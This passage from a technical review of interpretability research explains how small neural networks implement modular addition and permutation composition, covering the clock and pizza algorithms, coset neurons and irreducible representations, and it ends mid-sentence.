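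Clean circles are also less common than these examples suggest. Zhong and colleagues used a strict test that requires each of the embedding's first four principal components, the directions in which it varies most, to be close to a single wave. Among their transformers with perfect accuracy, 34% of those with one layer passed, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or three-dimensional Lissajous curves, which Zhong and colleagues left unexplained. Some of these may contain the usual Fourier features, because principal components can mix frequencies that are about equally strong, and plotting waves of different frequencies against each other produces a Lissajous curve.

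### How ReLU neurons double an angle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the hidden layer of a constant-attention transformer doubles the half angle. Suppose a hidden neuron receives a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency and the same phase φ, a fixed shift of the angle. Its input is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

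The second factor is a wave in the half angle. The ReLU clips off its negative half, and the clipped wave is a mixture of simpler ones:

ReLU(cos x) = 1/π + (1/2) cos x + (2/3π) cos 2x + smaller terms.

The cos 2x term contains the full angle w(a + b), which is what the network needs. To isolate it, the neuron's outgoing weight to candidate c follows the wave cos(wc + 2φ), whose phase is twice the incoming one. When many neurons with evenly spread phases add their contributions, the constant and the cos x term cancel. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, the sum becomes an integral over all phases:

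∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)).

The network thus gets the product in step 2 of the algorithm from many clipped sums. The pizza factor appears as an absolute value because flipping the wave's sign shifts x by half a turn, which leaves cos 2x unchanged.

Yip and colleagues describe the hidden layer as doing numerical integration, with each neuron contributing one rectangle to the area under a curve. In their main network, which used frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 modulo 59, the outgoing phases were almost exactly twice the incoming ones. The sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3–5%. They also derived bounds on this error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair of inputs. These bounds were much looser, at 48–70%, but any bound below 100% shows that the explanation accounts for some of the layer's behavior.

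Of 151 networks that differed only in their random seeds, 100 had neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights shared the same main frequency, without exception apart from neurons dominated by a constant. In 78 of these 100, the phases also came close to doubling at every frequency the network used.

Five hidden neurons per frequency could be enough for a usable approximation of the integral. With five evenly spaced phases, the constant and the cos x term still cancel exactly, and the smaller terms distort the result by only about a tenth. A narrow or very sparse network could therefore use this method.

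One result did not fit the pizza account. The logits of this constant-attention network were closer to the clock formula, which explained 98% of their variance, than to the pizza formula, which explained 86%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to weaker secondary frequencies. In most neurons, the second-strongest frequency was twice the main one, and it contributed a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)).

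This term helps most where the pizza factor is weakest, which is when a and b are nearly opposite on the main circle. There, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so the term supports the correct answer. When the two factors are combined in the best proportion, the result stays between about 0.42 and 0.72 for every pair, while the pizza factor alone ranges from almost 0 to 1. Zhong and colleagues had found a correction of the same form, which they call an accompanying pizza, in the embedding of their constant-attention network, where it mattered early in training but very little at the end.

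Clock-like logits can therefore come from a pizza mechanism with a correction. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports clock-like logits for addition modulo 31 with every learning rule and random seed it tested. Adding pizza terms to the fit raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial pizza logits. This is good evidence about those networks' output, but given Yip and colleagues' result, it doesn't establish how the hidden neurons produced that output.

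### Are the clock and the pizza one mechanism?

Two papers from 2025 argue that clock and pizza are less distinct than researchers had thought. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and the two cosets have only one number in common.

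The theorem does not help directly with p = 59, because 59 is prime and its cyclic group therefore has no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues instead define an approximate coset as a run of neighbouring numbers on the circle for a given frequency. At frequency 4, the neighbours of 11 are 26 and 55, because adding or subtracting 15 moves a number one place on that circle. Neurons at frequency 4 that support 11 also support 26 and 55 to some extent, while those at frequency 1 that support 11 also support 10 and 12. Only 11 gets strong support from both. As in the worked example, each frequency leaves a set of plausible answers, and the sets have only one answer in common.

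McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies this requires. They assume equal weights and m frequencies chosen at random, and prove that with probability at least ρ the margin exceeds δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 59, this means that four random frequencies give a margin above 0.4 at least half the time. The required number grows only with the logarithm of n, and the networks they trained on a wide range of moduli followed this trend.

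An important exception is networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, which use all of the roughly n/2 frequencies. Adding either a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. The network that Liu and colleagues trained with the length penalty has both, so we should expect it to use few frequencies even without the penalty.

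The main evidence for a shared mechanism comes from the first hidden layer. In networks of one to four layers, with and without attention, McCracken and colleagues found that the input to nearly every first-layer neuron was close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

a wave in a plus a wave in b with the same frequency. In networks without attention, they could replace neurons in every layer with sums of such waves and usually keep perfect accuracy. In transformers, layers after the first also contained waves in a + b. The clock account puts the multiplication in the attention layer, so a standard transformer should have neurons with mostly products as inputs in its first hidden layer. Sums of waves are what the pizza account predicts.

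In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) prove that if the two phases φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency form a two-dimensional disc, the same one that the pizza algorithm uses. If the phases vary independently, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. They found the disc in both the supposed clock and the supposed pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in each.

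Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each hidden neuron most. In the two transformers, which used different kinds of attention, the strongest pairs lay close to a = b, as expected if the phases are equal. A statistical distance between the two transformers' distributions of strongest pairs was only 0.02–0.03. The architecture that clearly differed had no attention and joined the embeddings of a and b end to end instead of adding them. Its distance from the two transformers was 0.17–0.21, and it learned the torus.

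This fourth architecture matters most for the comparison with length-penalized networks, because Liu and colleagues also joined the embeddings end to end. A short calculation shows what independent phases change. The neuron's input can be rewritten as

2 cos((w(a − b) + φ − ψ)/2) × cos((w(a + b) + φ + ψ)/2).

When φ = ψ, every neuron at this frequency has an output near zero for the same input pairs. When the difference φ − ψ varies between neurons, each neuron responds weakly to different pairs, and other neurons respond more strongly to those pairs. If the phases are evenly spread, the first factor has the same average strength for every pair, so the pizza algorithm's weakness disappears. The logits then have the clock form, although no neuron performs a multiplication.

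There is therefore strong evidence that these networks share a mechanism at the level of Fourier features. They all place numbers on circles at a few frequencies, pass sums of waves through a nonlinear function, and score each candidate answer c with waves in a + b − c. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that transformers with either kind of attention combine pizza-like neurons in the first layer with clock-like terms in later layers and the logits.

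Some of the distinction between clock and pizza remains. The two kinds of attention still differ strongly on one of the measures that Zhong and colleagues designed to separate the two algorithms, and the networks they examined responded differently when only some circles remained. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that a few first-layer neurons in standard transformers receive a wave in a + b directly, so attention does some of the multiplying, though only weakly. The approximate Chinese Remainder account is broad enough to fit almost any network that combines a few frequencies. Two networks that fit it use the same kind of features, but they could still differ in how their phases are related and which pairs they handle worst.

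### Why neurons specialize and outvote errors

Single-frequency neurons appear in ordinary networks without any penalty designed to produce them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain why. They studied networks with one hidden layer that add the two inputs before the nonlinear function. At the start of training, the weights of every neuron are a random mixture of all frequencies. Let α and β be the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and let D be the mismatch between twice the incoming phase and the outgoing phase. While the weights are small, these quantities change approximately as follows:

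- α grows at the rate 2pαβ cos D.
- β grows at the rate pα² cos D.
- D moves toward zero.

Each frequency grows independently of the others, but it grows faster as its strengths increase and its phases line up, so a small early lead becomes a large one. He et al. compare this to a lottery in which the initial weights are the tickets. The frequency that starts with high strength and a small mismatch comes to dominate the neuron. The same process produces the doubled phases that the numerical integration requires, since D = 0 means that the outgoing phase is twice the incoming one.

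He and colleagues prove these results for neurons that square their input, trained on the full table from small initial weights. Their experiments with ReLU networks modulo 23 showed the same pattern. When they replaced the ReLU in a trained network with an absolute value or a square, accuracy stayed at 100%, but with a cube or no nonlinear function it fell to about 4%, the level of guessing. A ReLU is half the sum of its input and the input's absolute value, and only the absolute value can double an angle.

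A single neuron is still a poor calculator. For a neuron that squares its input, the contribution to the logit of c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the square brackets favours the correct answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase φ and may favour any candidate. If the phases of the neurons at one frequency are evenly spread, these two terms cancel across the neurons and the first remains. He et al. describe this as a majority vote, since each neuron is biased but the biases point in different directions.

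The vote doesn't remove every error, because the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2) is the same for all neurons at a given frequency. Multiplying the correct wave by this factor gives half of that wave plus a quarter each of cos(w(2a − c)) and cos(w(2b − c)). With all frequencies present, the logits therefore have false peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true one. For 40 + 30 modulo 59, the correct answer is 11, and the next-highest logits would be at 21 and 1. The correct answer still has the highest logit, and larger weights increase its lead as much as the loss requires.

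According to He and colleagues, most of what weight decay removes during grokking is the losing frequencies in each neuron, which grew alongside the winning one while the network memorized the training data.

If the initial weights determine which frequencies a network learns, networks with different random seeds should learn different ones. In Yip and colleagues' 151 networks, the main frequencies were indeed spread roughly evenly over the possible values. Two networks with different frequencies may still be using the same algorithm with the numbers in a different order, because replacing every number a with ka modulo p turns a circle of frequency k into one of frequency 1.

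## How do ordinary networks compose permutations?

On the clock, adding two angles is the same as multiplying two rotation matrices. Permutations have no angles to add, but multiplying the matrices of an irrep also composes the permutations they stand for. Chughtai and colleagues therefore proposed a single algorithm for every finite group. For an irrep ρ, the embedding turns a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), the hidden layer computes their product ρ(ab), and the last layer gives each candidate c the score

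χ(abc⁻¹) = trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹).

Here c⁻¹ is the inverse of c, and χ is the character of the irrep. A character is largest at the identity, and abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c = ab, so no candidate gives a larger value than the correct answer. If the irrep is faithful, every other candidate gives a smaller value. As in the clock algorithm, only the product requires a nonlinear function. For modular addition, the character is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

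### Scoring by agreement

Chughtai and colleagues' main example is S5, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. The standard irrep of S5 is the four-dimensional counterpart of the tetrahedron irrep, and its character is again the number of objects that a permutation leaves in place, minus one. For abc⁻¹, this is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one, so the score measures how closely the candidate c agrees with the right answer, ab.

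The correct answer, ab, agrees on all five objects and scores 4. A wrong answer can't agree with it on exactly four, so the closest wrong answers agree on three and score 2. They differ from ab by one exchange, so they have the opposite sign. The sign irrep can't identify the correct answer alone, because 60 of the 120 candidates have the right sign, but it helps distinguish ab from these closest wrong answers.

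| How c differs from ab | Candidates | Standard score | Sign score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| One exchange | 10 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Three-cycle | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two separate exchanges | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four-cycle | 30 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Five-cycle | 24 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three-cycle and a separate exchange | 20 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Adding the sign raises the margin from 2 to 3. The network gets the full increase as long as it gives the sign at least half as much weight as the standard irrep.

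### Inside a network trained on S5

Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons on 40% of the 14,400 products in the S5 table, using weight decay. The network had separate embeddings for a and b because their order matters. After training, its logits had a correlation of 0.767 with the standard character, 0.509 with the sign character, and zero with the characters of the other irreps. The standard and sign characters are uncorrelated, so together they explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits. These correlations imply that the sign had about two thirds of the weight of the standard irrep, which is enough for the full margin.

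The weights had the same simple structure. An embedding of 120 symbols can have a rank of up to 120, with columns that contain 120 independent functions on the group. This network's embeddings had a rank of only 17, with 16 dimensions for the entries of the standard irrep's 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign. In the hidden layer, 119 neurons handled only the standard irrep, 7 handled only the sign, and the other two never fired. Similarly, most neurons in the addition networks handled a single frequency.

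The evidence for the product ρ(ab) is less clear. Entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b) accounted for 77% of the variance in the standard neurons' output, and entries of ρ(ab) for only 11%. A ReLU multiplies only roughly, and most of its input remains in its output. However, ablations showed that the network depends on the small part of the output that contains the product.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
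| None | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Remove the standard ρ(ab) from the hidden layer | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign ρ(ab) from the hidden layer | 0.0009 |
| Replace the hidden neurons with exact entries of ρ(ab) | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pass only the parts outside the 17 directions to the logits | 4.80 |

Guessing uniformly among 120 answers gives a loss of 4.79. Removing ρ(a) and ρ(b) from the hidden layer's output made no difference. The large gap between the two irreps is consistent with the scores above, since the standard irrep is enough to determine the answer and the sign irrep only increases the margin.

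These results are good evidence of what the hidden layer outputs, but weaker evidence of how it computes that output. The entries of ρ(ab) are functions of the answer, so a hidden layer could produce them without multiplying two matrices.

### Which irreps appear

Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks on S5 that differed only in their random seeds. Most learned the sign and standard irreps. Some learned one of the two five-dimensional irreps, or the standard irrep multiplied by the sign, and none learned the six-dimensional one. The number of irreps each network learned also varied, and two was the most common number. The networks consistently learned the sign early in training, long before they could generalize. The main network learned the sign after about 250 steps and the standard irrep after about 50,000.

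Chughtai and colleagues also examined six other groups, with four seeds each, using both a transformer and a network without attention. Every network contained the features that the representation algorithm requires, but which irreps it learned was partly chance. This is the main evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. Transformers consistently learned fewer irreps than networks without attention, despite having more parameters. Changing the width of the hidden layer from 32 to 256 did not noticeably affect which irreps appeared, although some narrow networks dropped the sign irrep late in training and used the space for a larger one.

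Two networks trained on the same table can therefore learn different irreps because they started from different weights. A difference in irreps between a length-penalized network and an ordinary one doesn't, by itself, show that the penalty had an effect.

Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that the networks learned the standard irrep much more often than its product with the sign irrep. Both have four dimensions, and the product gives better performance for the same total weight.

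### Neurons that fall silent on a coset

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on S5 and on the permutations of six objects, and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the network works out which cosets the answer does not belong to and eliminates candidates until one is left, and that, except for the sign, it never multiplies matrices.

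Stander and colleagues started from a pattern in single neurons. The input to a hidden neuron is the sum of two numbers, one that depends on a and one that depends on b. Each could take 120 different values, one per permutation, but in the trained networks it usually took only a few, one for each coset of some subgroup. To measure this, they added up the variance within each coset and divided it by the neuron's total variance, for each of the 156 subgroups of S5. The ratio is zero if the neuron is constant on each coset. Over 99.2% of the neurons in 128 networks on S5 and 100 on the larger group had a ratio below 1 for at least one subgroup, and for most of them the lowest ratio was below 10⁻⁶.

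The simplest case is the subgroup of even permutations. If a neuron receives sgn(a) − sgn(b), where sgn is the sign, its input is zero whenever a and b have the same sign and ab is therefore even. A ReLU would lose the negative inputs, but a partner neuron with the opposite weights recovers them, and the two outputs add up to an absolute value. The sign of the answer is then

sgn(ab) = 1 − |sgn(a) − sgn(b)|.

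The two accounts agree here, because the matrices of the sign irrep are single numbers and this formula multiplies them.

If the subgroup is the even permutations, the cosets of a and b determine the coset of ab. The only other subgroups of S5 with this property are the whole group and the identity alone. The network avoids this limitation by using different subgroups for a and b. Suppose a pair of neurons checks whether ab sends object 5 to place 1. Let k be the place where b sends object 5, and let j be the place whose contents a moves to place 1. Since b acts before a, ab sends object 5 to place 1 exactly when j = k. All choices of a with the same j form a coset of one subgroup, and all choices of b with the same k form a coset of another.

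In Stander and colleagues' example, a sends j to 1 and b sends 5 to k. The neuron receives 6 − 2j from a and 2k − 6 from b, for a total of 2(k − j), which is zero exactly when ab sends 5 to 1. If b sends 5 to 2 and a sends 4 to 1, the total is −4, so this neuron outputs 0 and its partner with reversed signs outputs 4. The outgoing weights then lower the score of every candidate that sends 5 to 1, relative to the others.

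There are 25 conditions of this type, one for each object and each place. A wrong candidate sends at least one object to a different place than ab does, so at least one pair of neurons pushes it down. The correct answer is the only candidate that no pair pushes down. Networks also used other subgroups in the same way, including one with 20 elements and therefore only six cosets.

Ablation supported the importance of these neurons. When Stander and colleagues removed every neuron whose ratio was 1 or more, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. With a stricter threshold of 10⁻⁷, the median network lost 42 of its 128 neurons and still had perfect accuracy, although accuracy collapsed in many other networks.

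### What the coset account disputes

Stander and colleagues accept much of the earlier evidence but explain it differently. They argue that the logits correlate with a character because the network in effect counts the cosets that contain both ab and c. For the 25 conditions above, this count is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place. The standard character is the same count minus one, so the scores can't distinguish the two explanations. They also looked for complete irrep matrices in the weights and for multiplication of those matrices in the hidden layer, but found neither except for the sign representation.

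They give two further arguments, neither decisive. One is that subgroups and irreps don't match one to one. Some networks used the ten-element symmetry group of a pentagon, and the corresponding neurons belonged to one five-dimensional irrep in some runs and to the other in different runs. These are one circuit under the coset account but two under the representation account, though that difference is partly a matter of how finely to classify circuits.

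The other argument concerns the weights from the hidden neurons to the logits. These weights had a correlation of 81.4% between neurons that track the same coset, but about zero between neurons that track different subgroups of the same type, even though those neurons often share an irrep. Stander and colleagues conclude that the network organizes its neurons by coset and not by irrep. However, different entries of one irrep's matrix are uncorrelated, so a network that used the entries separately could show the same pattern.

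Stander and colleagues also made some changes to the networks that should damage a coset circuit and others that should leave it intact. For example, flipping the sign of *a*'s contribution should destroy the cancellation, but flipping the signs of both contributions should preserve it. All the results matched their predictions. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then repeated the tests on addition modulo 53, a group that has no useful cosets because 53 is prime. The table gives average accuracy over 128 networks for each task.

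| Change to the network | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Flip the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean +1 to the neurons' inputs | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 to the neurons' inputs | 98% | 83.17% |

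Every change affected both tasks in the same direction. Stander and colleagues had considered replacing the ReLU with the absolute value an especially informative test, because it lowered the loss on S5 from about 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻¹², which the representation account does not obviously explain. But it also lowered the loss on addition. Wu and colleagues explain both results by writing the ReLU of x as (x + |x|)/2. The x terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so using |x| instead of the ReLU doubles the useful part. The tests could have refuted the coset account, but their results are only weak evidence for it.

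### A set of vectors that the group permutes

Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains why both descriptions fit. In many networks, the neurons for an irrep are built from a small set of vectors that the irrep's matrices only rearrange. In networks trained on S4, four such vectors extracted from the weights were the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Each permutation of the four objects moves the tetrahedron onto itself, so every corner lands on a corner.

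Let B be the set of vectors, let u and u′ be any two members of it (possibly the same one), and let v be one further vector that all the neurons of the circuit share. The circuit gives each candidate c the score

−Σ (u · ρ(c)u′) × ReLU[u · ρ(a)v − v · ρ(b)u′],

where the sum runs over all pairs u, u′ in B and the dot stands for the dot product. In the simplest case each pair has its own neuron. The ReLU contains the neuron's input, and the factor before it, with the minus sign, is its outgoing weight to c.

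If we picture v pointing upward, each corner of the tetrahedron has a height along v. The first term in the ReLU is the height of the corner that a moves to u, and the second is the height of the corner where b sends u′. If these are the same corner, then ab sends u′ to u, the two heights cancel, and the neuron outputs zero. Otherwise it may fire. If the corners have length 1, its outgoing weight is −1 for candidates that send u′ to u and +1/3 for all others, so firing lowers the scores of the former.

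This is a coset neuron. With five vectors at heights 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the formula reproduces Stander and colleagues' example exactly. But the contributions of a and b are also combinations of the entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b), as the representation account requires. The network compares one number from each matrix, many times, and the total depends on the matrix of the product, although the network doesn't compute the full matrix product in any one place.

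The last point follows from a change of variables. Adding over all pairs of corners gives the same total if a and b first rearrange them. The score therefore depends only on g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. For the tetrahedron, the whole sum simplifies to

constant − (2/3) Σ |height of the corner where g sends i − height of corner i|,

with one term for each corner i. The correct answer moves no corner and loses nothing. If the heights are 3, 1, −1 and −3, exchanging the top two corners changes two heights by 2 each, so that candidate scores 2.67 below the correct one. Exchanging the highest and lowest corners costs 8. The four heights have to be different, because exchanging two corners at the same height would cost nothing and would tie with the correct answer.

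The margin in this example is 2.67 for every a and b. A complete circuit on S4 has a clear margin for every pair, so it needs only one irrep. In the pizza algorithm, each frequency nearly fails on some pairs of numbers, and the network needs other frequencies to get those pairs right.

### How the two accounts fit together

Wu and colleagues prove that a function on the group has the form u · ρ(g)v, with u in a set of this kind, exactly when it belongs to a single irrep and is constant on the cosets of some subgroup. Neither property implies the other. The function that marks the permutations of four objects that keep object 4 in place is constant on cosets, but it doesn't belong to a single irrep, since only a quarter of it belongs to the trivial one. The standard character belongs to a single irrep but isn't constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element, since it reaches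 its maximum only at the identity. Each earlier account had therefore described one of two properties that the neurons share.

An informal 2026 experiment, its author's first project in the field, compared irreps with cosets on two groups of order 104 that have the same character table. It found no information about cosets beyond what the networks' irreps already supplied. This result fits this picture, but the experiment covered only one pair of groups and only subgroups whose left and right cosets coincide.

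The sets of vectors also help to explain why networks prefer some irreps to others, which puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. A complete circuit needs at least one neuron for every pair of vectors, so a set of n vectors needs at least n² neurons. The smallest set for the standard irrep of S5 has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest set for its product with the sign has 10 vectors and needs 100. Wu and colleagues report that networks learn the irreps of S5 more often when their smallest sets are smaller. The six-dimensional irrep, which none of Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks learned, needs 20 vectors and 400 neurons, but their hidden layer had only 128.

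The same count for S4 gives 9 neurons for the triangle irrep, 16 for the tetrahedron and 36 for the cube. The sign needs only two neurons. A penalty on connections should favour the smaller circuits, but the triangle and the sign together cannot identify all 24 permutations, because each assigns the same matrix to the identity and the three double exchanges. A network restricted to complete circuits would need the tetrahedron or the cube.

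Wu and colleagues checked their explanation on 100 networks trained on S5, partly by using it to prove lower bounds on accuracy, and it held for 55. It held for 52 of 100 networks on S4 and only 22 of 100 on the even permutations of five objects. In some of the exceptions, the vector v varied from neuron to neuron. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. In the others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron, which was much more common on S4 than on S5. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the addition networks approximate an integral.

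The network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed in most detail may be an exception. If a circuit on S5 has five vectors and a single v, the standard character can explain at most 57% of the variance in its scores, whatever the heights. In their network, that character explained about 79% of the variance that remained after accounting for the sign. The share can be higher if v varies within a plane, as it did in the first type of exception. Even so, all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had neurons that belonged to single irreps and were constant on cosets, so the uncertainty is about how the neurons combine.

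### Why neurons settle on one irrep

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training produces part of this structure. An earlier result showed that each neuron in an addition network settles on a single frequency, and the paper's theorem extends this to all finite groups. The paper describes a neuron by three coefficient matrices for each irrep: A for its weights from a, B for its weights from b, and C for its outgoing weights. For example, the neuron's input from a is the sum over irreps of the irrep's dimension times the trace of Aρ(a).

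With random initial weights, the theorem gives three results that hold with probability 1:

- A, B and C shrink to zero for every irrep except one. (If that irrep has complex matrices, its conjugate survives too, but this doesn't happen for permutations.)
- The three surviving matrices have rank one.
- C becomes a positive multiple of BA.

A rank-one matrix is a column vector times a row vector. If A is v times the transpose of u, the trace of Aρ(a) is u · ρ(a)v, which is the first term in Wu and colleagues' formula. The neuron uses a single number from the irrep's matrix instead of all its entries. The relation between C and BA also matches the formula, because the outgoing weight uses the same u and u′ as the two inputs. Wu and colleagues had already found both properties in trained ReLU networks.

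The proof treats training as a climb. While the lengths of the weight vectors stay fixed, gradient flow (gradient descent in infinitely small steps) increases the quantity

Ω = Σ (dimension of ρ) × trace of C*BA,

where the sum runs over all irreps except the trivial one and C* is the conjugate transpose of C. This quantity is large when the outgoing weights line up with the product of the incoming ones. There are other points where the climb could stop, for instance with two irreps in one neuron. He and colleagues show that these points are either unstable or reachable only from a negligible set of initial weights.

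The theorem's assumptions are fairly restrictive. The neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU, and the network trains on the full table, so the theorem does not address generalization to missing entries. At first, training changes only the directions of the weight vectors, while the output scale stays fixed at a small value. The proof also replaces the usual loss with an approximation that is accurate while the logits are small. He and colleagues prove that a wide network reaches perfect accuracy for commutative groups whose only self-conjugate irrep is the trivial one. They show this for non-commutative groups only by experiment, on a group with 21 elements.

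The theorem explains why a neuron belongs to one irrep, but not why it is constant on cosets. It allows u to point in any direction, and for most directions u · ρ(g)v takes a different value for every permutation g. It also doesn't imply that the neurons of one irrep share a vector v. Something else in the training of ReLU networks must produce the small sets of vectors. Weight decay is a plausible candidate because the networks with a shared v had smaller weights.

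In He and colleagues' experiments on S4, the usual preference among irreps was also reversed. Neurons learned irreps of higher dimension more often, because random initial weights give those irreps a larger share from the start. On S5, Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the sign and standard irreps much more often than the others and never learned the largest one. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different groups, and one counted neurons while the other counted networks. They also differed in the activation function, the share of the table used for training and the use of weight decay, any of which could affect the irreps a network learns.

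## What would show that two networks use the same algorithm?

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that got every sum right and concluded that they used different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the same two networks shared one algorithm. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups compared different things. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza algorithm by the pattern of its logits, not by the circuit that produces them, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked mainly at the inputs to the first hidden layer. A comparison of length-penalized and ordinary networks could run into the same problem unless we first decide what must match for two algorithms to count as the same.

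### Five levels of agreement

Suppose that for some symbol, one embedding neuron has the value cos θ₁ = 0.8 and another has the value cos θ₂ = 0.2, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the symbol's angles at two frequencies. A hidden neuron applies weights 1 and 0 to them, so its input is 0.8. If we rotate the embedding by 45 degrees, the two values become 0.42 and 0.71. If we rotate the weights by the same angle, both become 0.71, and the hidden neuron's input is still 0.42 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.8, so nothing later in the network changes. A weighted sum of the two embedding neurons can still recover either cosine. But each embedding neuron now responds to both frequencies, and the weights are different.

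| Level | When two networks agree | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | They give the same answer for every pair | Same |
| Logits | They give every candidate the same score for every pair, up to an overall scale | Same |
| Intermediate quantities | Weighted sums of one network's neurons give the quantities in the other's, stage by stage | Same |
| Division of labour | Matching neurons handle the same quantities | Changed |
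| Weights | Matching connections have the same strength | Changed |

Two networks with identical weights match in every other respect. Networks that give the same answers may still differ in everything else, including their logits, as the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition do.

If the length penalty only makes a known algorithm readable, both networks should compute the same kinds of intermediate quantities, which are the third level, but their division of labour and weights can differ in any way. The claim that the penalty produces a different solution is interesting only if the intermediate quantities differ too, since nobody doubts that the wiring differs. Modularity scores and wiring diagrams describe the last two levels, so they can't show which claim is right.

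Liu and colleagues had the same problem when their wiring diagrams changed from one random seed to the next. They call for theory to "characterize equivalent classes of neural networks", which would separate superficial changes from fundamental ones. Weight symmetries are part of the answer, because they are changes to the weights that leave the network's whole function intact. They aren't enough here, because two separately trained networks almost never compute exactly the same function.

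Networks trained on addition can pick different frequencies. Renumbering the inputs sometimes removes this difference. For example, doubling every number modulo 59 relates a network with frequencies 1, 4 and 16 to one with frequencies 2, 8 and 27. No renumbering relates the first network to one with frequencies 1, 2 and 3, but both may still place numbers on circles and combine the angles in the same way. A sensible standard is therefore to treat the frequencies as settings of the algorithm and compare the steps. For permutations, the choice of irrep can be treated as a setting too, although irreps differ more from one another than frequencies do.

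### The spectrum of the embedding

The simplest test breaks each embedding coordinate into frequencies or irreps and adds up the squared coefficients for each one over all coordinates. The resulting spectrum gives the share of the embedding in each frequency or irrep. Rotating the embedding doesn't change these sums, so we can compare the spectra of ordinary and length-penalized networks directly.

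Chughtai and colleagues note that the irreps together span every possible embedding, so every network has a spectrum, whatever it has learned, and only a sparse one is surprising. For addition modulo 59, a random embedding would put about 3.4% of its non-constant part in each of the 29 frequencies, so a network with most of its embedding in three frequencies would stand out.

The test is much weaker for the permutations of four objects. A random embedding puts a share of d²/24 in an irrep of dimension d, which is 37.5% for each of the three-dimensional irreps (the tetrahedron and the cube), 16.7% for the triangle and 4.2% for the sign. Finding three quarters of a trained embedding in the two three-dimensional irreps therefore wouldn't distinguish it from a random one. We would need to find one of those two nearly absent, or the sign far above 4%.

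A network may also contain frequencies it barely uses. In Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network, the three accompanying circles gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own. Even a perfectly sparse spectrum can't show how the network combines its inputs, because the clock and pizza algorithms start from the same circles.

### Fitting the logits

Each proposed algorithm implies a formula for the logits, which we can fit to the network's logits for every candidate answer and every pair of inputs. Modulo 59, there are 59³ = 205,379 of these logits. Nanda and colleagues fitted a sum of five clock terms, one for each main frequency, to the logits of their transformer. The sum had only five adjustable numbers but explained 95% of the variance. Replacing the network's logits with the fitted formula lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

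A good fit can still be misleading. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that the clock formula explains 0.81 of the variance of artificial pizza logits, and that the pizza formula explains 0.81 of the variance of artificial clock logits. We can check this number by hand. A pizza logit is a clock logit multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. The average of this factor is 2/π, and the average of its square is 1/2. The squared correlation between the two formulas is the square of the first average divided by the second:

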